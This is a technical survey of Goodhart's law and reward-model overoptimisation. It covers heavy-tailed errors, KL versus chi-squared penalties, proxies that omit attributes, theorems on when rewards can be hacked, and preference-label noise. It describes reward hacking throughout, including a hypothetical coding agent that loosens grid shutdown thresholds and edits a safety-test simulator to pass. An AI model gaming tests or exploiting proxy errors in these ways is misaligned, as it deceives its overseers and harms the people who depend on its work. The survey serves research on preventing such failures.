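*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws a political conclusion from these results. It argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, that a strong Goodhart effect is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, and that the optimisation of general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit in principle. The first claim has good support, because the three tests in the table above were nearly identical at the top 50%, so experience with mild selection would not have revealed which one would fail. The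 second claim is weaker, because the paper infers it from how narrow the conditions for good outcomes are, not from measurements of actual errors. A developer who can check the true objective on a sample at each stage could also notice the decline when it starts, without having predicted it.

### KL penalties

Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. They hope that staying close to the original will keep the trained model from producing outputs on which the reward model is badly wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty works for light-tailed independent errors but can fail for heavy-tailed ones.

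Suppose the original model's scores exceed a large value t with probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves like the original except that it produces scores above t with probability 10/t. This raises the average score by at least about 10, because an event of probability 10/t now contributes at least t. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) · log(10t²)

For t = 1,000, this comes to about 0.15 nats, including the small negative contribution from all other outputs. For t = 1,000,000, it is 0.0003 nats. The policy can get the same increase in average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero if it shifts probability to rarer and more extreme scores. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

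Such a policy is no better than the original by the true objective. At t = 1,000 it gives ordinary answers 99% of the time. Kwa and colleagues show that if true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence near zero keeps the policy's average true value near the original level. In contrast, they prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent and the goal has no upper limit, the true value of the best policy grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

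The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies with a high reward and a low penalty exist, but not that training will find them. The paper considers it more likely that, with a fixed penalty weight, reward and KL divergence would both grow without limit, which might allow true value to grow too. It is more pessimistic about setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. It argues informally that if a policy already gets most of its reward from occasional extreme errors, it can gain more by making those errors more extreme than by keeping its ordinary answers good, and both use the same KL budget.

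Other penalties may do better. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared several in five environments and found that the χ² divergence often prevented reward hacking better than KL. The χ² divergence is the average of (q/p − 1)² over the original policy's outputs, where p is an output's original probability and q its new one. It punishes a policy heavily for producing things that the original almost never produced. In the example above, the χ² cost is about 100t, so it rises from 100,000 to 100 million as t goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the KL cost vanishes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a general bound:

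increase in average error ≤ (standard deviation of ξ) · √χ²

If the error has finite variance, a limit on χ² caps the damage whatever the shape of the tail, and reducing that variance lowers the cap.

Developers can also put a ceiling on the reward. Researchers who train AI systems on Atari games commonly clip each change in score to the range from −1 to 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that this backfires if the true objective is heavy-tailed, because a stock-trading system with clipped rewards is penalized no more for a huge loss than for any other loss beyond the limit. Clipping also doesn't help a firm that picks the top scorers, because it leaves their order unchanged or, if several reach the ceiling, ties them.

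Combining several metrics can help if their errors are independent, but averaging is a poor way to combine them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that an average is as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component, and they recommend estimators from robust statistics. The median is a simple one. Suppose three tests have independent errors, each with a tail exponent of 2.5 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding some large value. The average of the three errors exceeds that value about once in 50,000 cases. The median exceeds it about once in 33 million, because at least two of the errors must exceed it.

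### Do reward models have heavy tails?

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked approximately normal, except that it was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were.

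Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highest. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy could raise the average reward far more with the same KL divergence by choosing among ordinary outputs.

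Those models are small and old, but later work has not overturned the finding. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were trained for. Its test of a penalty designed for heavy tails required making the reward heavy-tailed artificially. The paper suggests that heavy tails may matter more when prompts change or the reward model is badly calibrated.

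*Best-of-Tails* (2026) measures the tail separately for each prompt, whereas a histogram over all prompts would hide the individual tails. However, its rewards lie between 0 and 1, so extreme values are impossible, and it uses "heavy" differently, to mean that many outputs score close to 1.

A light-tailed metric M is weak evidence that the errors are harmless, because M can be light-tailed while G and ξ are both heavy-tailed, if their extremes cancel. Kwa and colleagues consider this unusual, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a plausible way for it to happen. In a five-star rating system, a few dangerous products might get normal ratings. The error for each of these products is enormous because its true value is so low, but nobody can see this heavy tail of harm from the ratings, which all stay within a narrow range.

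Light-tailed independent errors also cannot explain the decline in true value that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on the true objective, though they allow that a better search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's models may differ from open models.

### Errors that depend on the goal

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these theorems. A reward model, for instance, may overrate exactly those wrong answers that sound confident.

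Suppose first that G and ξ are jointly normal with mean zero, but correlated. The derivation for independent errors carries over, except that the covariance of G and M now has a second term:

E[G | M = m] = m · (Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ)) / Var(M)

The denominator is positive, so selecting high scores helps only if Var(G) + Cov(G, ξ) is positive. If r is the correlation between goal and error, this condition becomes

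SD(G) + r · SD(ξ) > 0

With r = −0.5, selecting harder makes the true outcome worse once the error's standard deviation exceeds twice the goal's. The table gives the true gain from picking the candidate with the highest proxy score out of 1,000, in standard deviations of G.

| SD(ξ) / SD(G) | Independent error | Correlation −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.62 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 0 |
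| 3 | 1.02 | −0.61 |

The last entry is worse than random choice, which cannot happen with independent errors. This failure is easy to detect in the jointly normal case because the metric correlates negatively with the objective across the whole population, so checking a random sample would reveal the problem before any selection.

As long as the condition holds, rescaling the metric turns correlated normal errors into independent ones with a different noise share. For example, if goal and error have equal variance and r is −0.5, the metric behaves exactly like one with independent errors and a noise share of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

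*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* assumes that the objective varies more than the error, and this assumption guarantees that the condition holds.

When the goal and the error are not jointly normal, the error can depend on the goal without being correlated with it, and checking the correlation will then miss the problem. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G is normal with standard deviation 1. Candidates with G between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other candidates have no error. The metric is unbiased at every value of G, and all the errors are light-tailed.

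Selecting harder can nevertheless lower the average true value, because only mediocre candidates can score above their true value. Among candidates who score above 1, about 37% of the total, the average true value is 0.74. Among those who score above 3.5, about 3%, it is only 0.31. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly towards 1. The limit must be 1, not 0 as the paper states, because candidates at the upper edge of the noisy group need the smallest error to pass. If everyone had the noisy group's errors, the average would grow without limit, so measuring the best and worst candidates perfectly makes extreme selection less useful.

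True value can also fall without limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes a simple case in which very bad candidates have a huge error that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size grows fast enough with how bad they are. The metric remains unbiased, but the highest scores go mostly to very bad candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting harder can make the true outcome worse even if the error has the same variance for every candidate. In their example, the true value G is always negative, with an average of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. The error has mean zero and variance ε² at every value of G, but its tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates, with the tail exponent falling from 4 towards 3 as G goes from 0 to minus infinity. As the selection threshold rises, the average true value of the selected candidates goes to minus infinity. Knowing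 the variance of the error, however small, is therefore not enough to rule this out.

The average true value in this example falls extremely slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. With ε = 1, candidates who score above a million have an average true value of roughly −3.5, and fewer than one candidate in 10¹⁸ scores that high. The example proves that a guarantee is impossible, but it doesn't show that a realistic selector risks making the true outcome worse.

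A much faster decline appears in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. There G is positive with an exponential distribution and an average of 1, and large errors go together with small values of G. The error follows a power law overall. Above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

(η/m)^(b − 1)

where η is the smallest possible error and b − 1 is the tail exponent. The goal falls to zero, its minimum, and it falls faster for a larger b, which means a lighter tail. The paper emphasises this reversal, since for independent errors a heavier tail is worse.

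The reversal comes from comparing metrics at the same score. The chance of scoring above m is also about (η/m)^(b − 1), so the average true value of the selected candidates is approximately equal to the fraction kept, however heavy the tail is. A firm that keeps the top 1% gets an average true value of about 0.01, and one that keeps the top 0.1% gets about 0.001. For a given fraction kept, the damage in this example depends on how the error and the goal are linked.

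## Does the gap close when the noise is removed?

Removing noise from a metric closes the gap only if the clean metric ranks the available options in the same order as the true objective. A noise-free metric that leaves out something important can still lead an optimiser to a bad result.

Suppose a worker splits ten hours between tasks a and b, and the true value of the work is √a + √b. Each extra hour on a task adds less than the hour before, so the best split is five hours each, which is worth 4.47. The metric records the hours spent on task a and nothing else. Maximising it puts all ten hours into task a, and the true value falls to 3.16.

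Averaging away the noise does not close the gap if the noise is redrawn for each reading of a and averages zero. The expected reading is still a, and its maximum is still at (10, 0).

Removing the noise can even make the outcome worse. Suppose a manager tries all eleven whole-hour splits, takes one reading of each and keeps the split with the highest reading. If the noise is large enough, the choice is effectively random, and the average true value is 4.09. With exact readings, the manager always picks (10, 0) and gets 3.16. Removing the noise lowers the true value here because it lets the manager select more effectively on a misleading metric.

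### Noise and distortion in pay

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper on multitask incentives models a worker who divides attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A bonus for a measured task draws attention away from the others, as when teachers paid for test results neglect what the test leaves out. If an unmeasured task is essential and people will do some work without a bonus, the best contract can be a fixed wage, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Noise matters in this model only because it makes pay risky, so a more precise measure would not make a bonus worthwhile in this case.

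George Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) treats noise and distortion as separate properties of a measure. In a simple version of the model, f lists how much an hour of effort on each task is worth to the employer, and g lists how much it adds to the measure. The angle θ between these two vectors is the distortion. The measure also has noise with variance σ², and the worker has risk aversion r. If effort has a quadratic cost and the employer sets the best bonus rate, the employer and worker together obtain this fraction of the greatest possible surplus:

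cos²θ · |g|² / (|g|² + rσ²)

Removing the noise raises the second factor to 1 but leaves the first unchanged. Suppose two tasks are equally valuable, so f = (1, 1). Even without noise, a measure of one task alone has g = (1, 0), which is 45° away from f.

| What the measure rewards | Angle | rσ² | Share of possible surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 45° | 1 | 0.25 |
| One task | 45° | 0 | 0.50 |
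| Both tasks, one at double weight | 18° | 0 | 0.90 |
| Both tasks equally | 0° | 1 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks equally | 0° | 0 | 1.00 |

The employer does better with the noisy measure of both tasks than with the exact measure of one. In this version, effort on one task does not make effort on the other harder, so a distorted bonus achieves less than it could but never does harm. The harm in the ten-hour example comes from the fixed budget. Once all ten hours are in use, every hour added to *a* must come out of *b*.

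### Metrics that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this kind of trade-off in general, using a model without noise. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources restrict which combinations are possible. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of these attributes.

The paper's first theorem is that every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value if the machine's optimisation settles on a final state. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. The theorem assumes that resource use rises continuously with every attribute and that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.

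The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. True utility must also rise continuously with every attribute. For any utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must be infeasible or leave utility below u. Optimising the proxy then eventually pushes true utility down to any given u or below, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness holds, for example, if costs and benefits add up across attributes, the benefit per unit of cost shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows, and the marginal cost never drops below some positive level.

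Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each and a utility of 20. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to 7.07 of each, none of the other two, and a utility of 14.14. If the system starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, its utility is 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the proxy's two attributes raises utility to 20 and then lowers it to 14.14. The loss is limited here because squaring makes negative values count towards the limit as much as positive ones, so pushing diversity below zero would not free up resources for the proxy.

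Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to show that proxy optimisation does harm, because the omitted attributes may have a floor that stops the decline early. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although such functions can show the same rise and fall.

The ten-hour example supports the first objection. Suppose the worker starts with one hour on each task and eight idle hours, which is worth 2. To maximise a, the worker first spends the idle hours on it, which brings the split to (9, 1) and the value to 4. The worker then moves the last hour from b to a, and the value drops to 3.16, so optimisation has gone too far but the result is still better than the start.

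Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the current state. If the condition holds and the optimisation converges, the final state is worse than the starting one. In the example, no split with b = 0 is worth more than 3.16, so any starting split that gives b some time and is worth more than 3.16 meets the condition.

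Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the machine does no harm if it can hold the omitted attributes constant and the proxy equals true utility at those constant values. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility. A worker who starts with one hour on each task and may not reduce b stops at (9, 1), where the value is 4. The best possible value is 4.47. It is hard to hold constant a large number of attributes that nobody has listed.

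### Can an imperfect metric ever be safe?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when raising a proxy can never lower the true objective. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order, and as unhackable if no such pair exists.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot can only choose whether or not to clean each room. This proxy can leave the kitchen dirty, but increasing it never lowers the true value.

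The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can also clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy now ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that from some policy the system can make small changes in every direction, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A useful, unhackable proxy must therefore be equivalent to the true reward.

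This happens because expected reward is linear in a policy's visit counts, which record how often the policy takes each action in each situation, usually with later actions discounted. Each reward therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change in the visit counts raises one reward and lowers the other. Redrawn noise doesn't affect this, because the theorem is about expected rewards.

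Finite sets of policies are an exception, because every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between at least some policies but does not rank them all as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original theorem by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, any reward that is not constant either rises or falls throughout, so two such rewards rank the policies either identically or in reverse order.

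The 2026 paper also shows that limiting an AI system to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not restore safety, because those sets contain open sets too. But a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies wrongly, even if the difference is tiny and no training process would ever move from one to the other. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of safety, but it can't be used to predict how often optimisation does harm.

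### Why true value rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why the true reward typically rises and then falls as the proxy is optimised. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. The proxy and the true reward each have a direction of steepest increase. If the angle between these directions is below 90°, moving straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the surface, which still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward.

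A reader's comment on John Wentworth's essay *Constructing Goodhart* suggests a simple example of a gap without noise, which is clearest on a disc. Let the options be the points with x² + y² ≤ 2, the true value x + y and the proxy x. The directions in which the true value and the proxy increase fastest are 45° apart. From (0, 1), an optimiser moves right to the rim at (1, 1), and the true value rises from 1 to 2. It then moves along the rim to (1.41, 0), where the proxy is highest, and the true value falls to 1.41.

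Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such declines occur in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward and blended it with the other to make proxies at increasing distances from it. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The proxies contained no measurement noise, yet the true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The closer a proxy was to the true reward, the less likely a decline was. The percentage depends on how they chose the environments and blended the rewards, so it does not estimate the risk in real systems.

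They also derived a rule for stopping in time. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most θ. A step at angle φ to the proxy's direction gains ‖M‖ cos φ per unit of distance, where ‖M‖ is the proxy's steepest possible gain. The true reward's direction is at most φ + θ away from the step, so the true reward cannot fall while φ + θ is at most 90°. The designer should therefore stop as soon as

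gain in proxy / distance moved < sin θ · ‖M‖

On the disc, ‖M‖ is 1 and sin 45° is 0.71. Moving right gains 1 per unit of distance, but past (1, 1) the gain along the rim drops below 0.71, so the optimiser stops at the true optimum.

To be safe, the rule must protect against every true reward within the angle, so it can stop too early. For example, the function x − y is also 45° from x. If that were the true reward, stopping at (1, 1) would yield 0, while continuing to (1.41, 0) would yield 1.41. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The guarantee also fails if the designer underestimates the angle.

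Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a known correlation instead of a known angle. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under a reference policy, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. If a new policy raises the average proxy reward by p, then

true gain ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visit counts have moved from those of the reference policy. The first term is the true gain that the correlation predicts. The second is the most that the uncorrelated part of the true reward could lose. With r = 0.7 and p = 1, the guaranteed gain is 0.7 if χ² is 1, its smallest possible value for that p. It drops to 0.20 at a χ² of 1.5, and at 3 the policy may do harm, since the bound is −0.31. A designer should therefore seek proxy gains that require the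 least change in behaviour. Training on this bound gave better worst-case results in five environments than an earlier method that penalised χ² alone.

### Does the search method matter?

Someone who only samples candidates may be unable to tell a distorted metric from a noisy one. If candidates are normally distributed and vary equally in every direction, a noise-free metric at angle θ to the objective has a correlation of cos θ with it. At 45° this is 0.71, the same as for a metric with half its variance from independent noise. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates on either metric yields the same true gain on average, 2.29 standard deviations.

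If the metric has both faults, and redrawn noise makes up a share q of its variance, the correlation is

cos θ · √(1 − q)

With cos θ = 0.8 and q = 0.5, this is 0.57, and the best of 1,000 candidates has a true gain of 1.83. Removing all the noise raises the gain to 2.59, compared with 3.24 for a perfect metric. Removing noise helps here because the candidates have no edge at which further gains in the metric start to reduce true value.

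Wentworth's essay focuses on what the optimiser can change. In an old story it retells, Soviet nail factories were judged by the number of nails they made, so they produced huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If machines affect the value of the output only through the number of nails, that number is a safe guide for deciding how many machines to run. A smaller mould, however, yields more nails but makes each one smaller, so the number is a bad guide for choosing the mould. In general, the metric must be a bottleneck, meaning that every path from the optimiser's choices to the objective passes through it.

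The effect of maximising a metric also depends on the starting point. If a factory begins with a random mould that makes giant useless nails, switching to a smaller mould lets it make more nails of a more useful size. Wentworth argues that real organisations have usually made all such easy improvements already. They are then at a Pareto optimum, where improving one thing always worsens another. Maximising a metric from there must harm something the metric omits, though the net effect can still be good at first.

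A small error can also mislead local search, which follows the metric's slope, because the error can have a steep slope. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the true value is x, and the metric is x + 0.1 sin(100x). The error accounts for only about 6% of the metric's variance. Of 1,000 random points, the one that scores highest on the metric has a true value of about 0.96. But a local search that starts at a random point and moves uphill in small steps gets stuck on a nearby bump. On average, it raises the metric by 0.10 and the true value by only 0.002.

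A small experiment with neural networks found a similar difference. One network served as the true objective, and a second, the proxy, learned to imitate it from its exact values at 50 random points. Some inputs had high proxy scores by chance, and others reached them through 50 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy. At the same proxy score, the inputs from gradient ascent generally had lower true values. Best-of-100 sampling showed no such penalty, and could not have, because best-of-n chooses by score alone. A winner with a given score therefore has the same true value, on average, as any other random candidate with that score.

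The penalty reversed when the second network learned to match the slopes of the true objective instead of its values. Inputs from gradient ascent then did better than random ones with the same score. So a metric for local search needs accurate slopes, which a test of its average accuracy does not measure. The experiment used tiny networks and only ten repetitions, so it does not establish which method is safer in general. Sampling rarely finds an error that affects very few candidates, but gradient ascent finds it easily if many starting points lead uphill to it.

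### How much must a safe metric contain?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true objective a metric needs if an extremely capable agent will maximise that metric. They consider metrics that depend only on outcomes, and they assume the designer fixes the metric in advance.

The paper's definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is an agent that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's wishes. It achieves little but also does little damage. For example, a robot with an untrained control network falls over. The second is a highly capable agent that maximises an arbitrary, unrelated reward. It may rearrange the world with much worse results. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two levels.

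Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe metric must carry about the true objective:

bits ≥ KL(v, w) / p

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is the average result of maximising the best unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. KL(v, w) is the KL divergence between two coin flips that succeed with probabilities v and w. The denominator p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. A small p makes the requirement large because the metric must identify good alternatives for all the cases where the preferred outcome is impossible.

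Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the values of v, w and p. With v = 0.5, w = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the minimum is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which is manageable. Marklund and colleagues consider far larger amounts. They suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the metric might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For KL(v, w) to reach a terabyte with v still at 0.5, w would have to be roughly 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion.

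The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about any other blackout. A second version allows groups of outcomes with identical values, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about another. Real reward models depend on generalising from some outcomes to others, and the theorem does not determine how much this would reduce the requirement.

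Removing noise from a metric can only add information about what it already measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a coding agent manages software for an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. The agent reduces outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and it passes the tests by changing the simulator. Counting outages exactly would not prevent either change.

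The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can provide, some metric of that size improves on the ignorant agent's performance if the optimisation is weak enough. This requires that some of the policies that look equally good to an ignorant agent are better than others. The result does not identify the metric or the right amount of optimisation.

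### When removing noise is enough

In the simplest case, the metric's expected value always rises with the true objective. If the worker's metric were a noisy reading of √a + √b, averaging enough readings would lead to the (5, 5) split.

A metric that omits something can also be sufficient if the optimiser cannot affect what the metric omits. A count of nails is enough for a manager who controls only the number of machines, but not for one who also controls the mould. Giving an optimiser more freedom can therefore create a gap even if the metric and its noise stay the same.

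If some structural error remains, it does little harm as long as it is small for every available option. Suppose that after averaging, the metric M is never more than δ away from the objective G. Let c be the option with the highest metric and b the truly best one. Then

G(c) ≥ M(c) − δ ≥ M(b) − δ ≥ G(b) − 2δ

so the optimiser loses at most 2δ, however hard it searches. A small average error on ordinary options is not enough for this guarantee, because the optimiser may choose an option unlike any that the designer has tested.

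## Do cleaner preference labels make a reward model safer to optimise?

Cleaner labels let a developer optimise a reward model somewhat harder and reach a higher true reward, but they do not prevent overoptimisation. Even if every label is correct, the true reward can rise for a while and then fall.

### From comparisons to scores

To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

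1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))/β))

where r is an answer's reward and β controls how noisy the choices are. If two rewards differ by β, people pick the better answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3β, 95% of the time.

Training sets β to 1, since the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, and adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability of the recorded choices. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the model scores the recorded choice 2 points higher than the other answer, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. A wrong label therefore pushes the two scores in the wrong direction.

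Noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula is fairly mild, because most of the wrong labels concern answers of similar quality. It also carries information, because how often people choose A over B shows how much better A is. Noise-free labels do not determine the size of the gaps between scores, because a reward model that has the order right can always reduce its penalty further by widening those gaps. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue more broadly that Bradley-Terry training captures which answer people prefer but not by how much, so a reward model's error can grow without limit even if it fits the comparisons perfectly. The size of the gaps affects reinforcement learning but not best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

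Real preference labels are very noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75%. If annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong on 15 to 28% of comparisons. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates a noise rate of 39% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of about 320,000 human comparisons.

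The noise rate also varies between comparisons. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that an answer that violates explicit instructions clearly loses, whereas people reasonably disagree about whether practical help is better than empathy. Calling the minority's choice an error in the second case assumes a single true preference.

More data can compensate for random labelling errors. If a fraction q of the labels is wrong at random, estimating the gap between two closely matched answers takes 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many comparisons as with clean labels, or four times as many when q = 0.25.

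Any error a reward model learns from wrong labels stays constant after training, even if the labels were wrong at random.

### Overoptimisation without any label noise

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation, and their labels were noise-free. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring answer was always labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold reward.

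They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gain in gold reward closely followed

best-of-n: d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In both formulas, the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the entire gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at e² times that of the peak, or about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

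One of their test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. No annotator had mislabelled anything. The proxy had simply learned too little from its comparisons to recognise that the tornado was a bad answer. (Gold scores for a single question jump around, and the best of 30,000 scored well again.)

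Gao and colleagues suggest that b mainly reflects extremal Goodhart, where the policy produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Training once on 8,000 comparisons improved the proxy, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not. They found no simple formula for the effect of data size, so a developer could not use their results to work out how much optimisation a given number of labels supports.

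### How much true reward can a set of comparisons buy?

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives such a formula. Here M is the number of comparisons, not the metric, and K is the KL budget, the largest average KL divergence from the base policy that the developer allows.

Their model assumes that the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The base policy chooses among the relevant answers without knowing their rewards, and the new policy may use the comparisons. The new policy's expected gain in gold reward is then at most

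σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K comes from a general inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old one. Let f be t times an answer's reward, measured from the mean. Under the base policy this is normal with standard deviation tσ, so the inequality becomes

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

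Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ, which makes the limit as tight as possible, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K).

The part with M comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the labels contain no information about any others. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to a new prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of these, or ignore them if they are all below average. The expected maximum of N normal variables is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, and a similar calculation here gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

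This upper bound is the same for clean and noisy labels because the counting argument holds even for a policy chosen using the exact reward of every compared answer. Noise can still be harmful, since the bound would hold even if annotators flipped coins and the comparisons were useless.

Noise does affect how much gain the theory can guarantee. To prove a lower bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once. Clean labels reveal the complete ranking. With noisy labels, they score each answer by the fraction of its comparisons that it wins, which averages out much of the noise. In both cases, some policy within the budget achieves a gain of at least

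c · σ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))})

With clean labels, c is a universal constant, but with noisy labels it depends on β/σ, the noise in the choices relative to the real differences between answers. As K and p√(2M) grow, the guaranteed gain approaches σ√(2 min{K, log(p√(2M))}) whether the labels are clean or have any fixed level of noise.

The proof does not show how soon this happens. When β = 1.5σ, about a third of labels are wrong, and the proof's upper bound on the loss from noise drops below one σ only with more than 10¹⁹ answers. The actual loss is far smaller than this bound. Comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 noisy labels and determines each answer's reward to within about 0.3 to 0.4σ. Choosing the best of the 100 then yields roughly 7% less than it would with clean labels.

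### A KL budget that grows with the data

The two parts of the upper bound are equal when K = log(1 + 2pM), so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget prevents the policy from using everything it might learn from the labels, while divergence beyond this budget cannot bring any further gain. The table shows the budget for p = 0.01, an illustrative value, and the best-of-n size that would use it up.

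| Comparisons | KL budget in nats | Candidates for best-of-n | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.1 | 165 | 2.9σ |
| 30,000 | 6.4 | 1,630 | 3.6σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,300 | 4.2σ |
| 3,000,000 | 11.0 | 163,000 | 4.7σ |

Ten times as many comparisons add about 2.3 nats to the budget, which allows about ten times as many candidates. The highest possible gain rises much more slowly.

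Cleaning the labels should have a similarly modest effect. Suppose a quarter of 300,000 labels are wrong at random. By the rule above, the whole set is equivalent to about 75,000 clean labels, so the budget is 1.4 nats smaller and the highest possible gain 8% lower than if all 300,000 were clean. This estimate is rough because the theorem itself does not convert noisy labels into clean ones, but it suggests that correcting all the labels would help about as much as collecting four times as many of the same quality.

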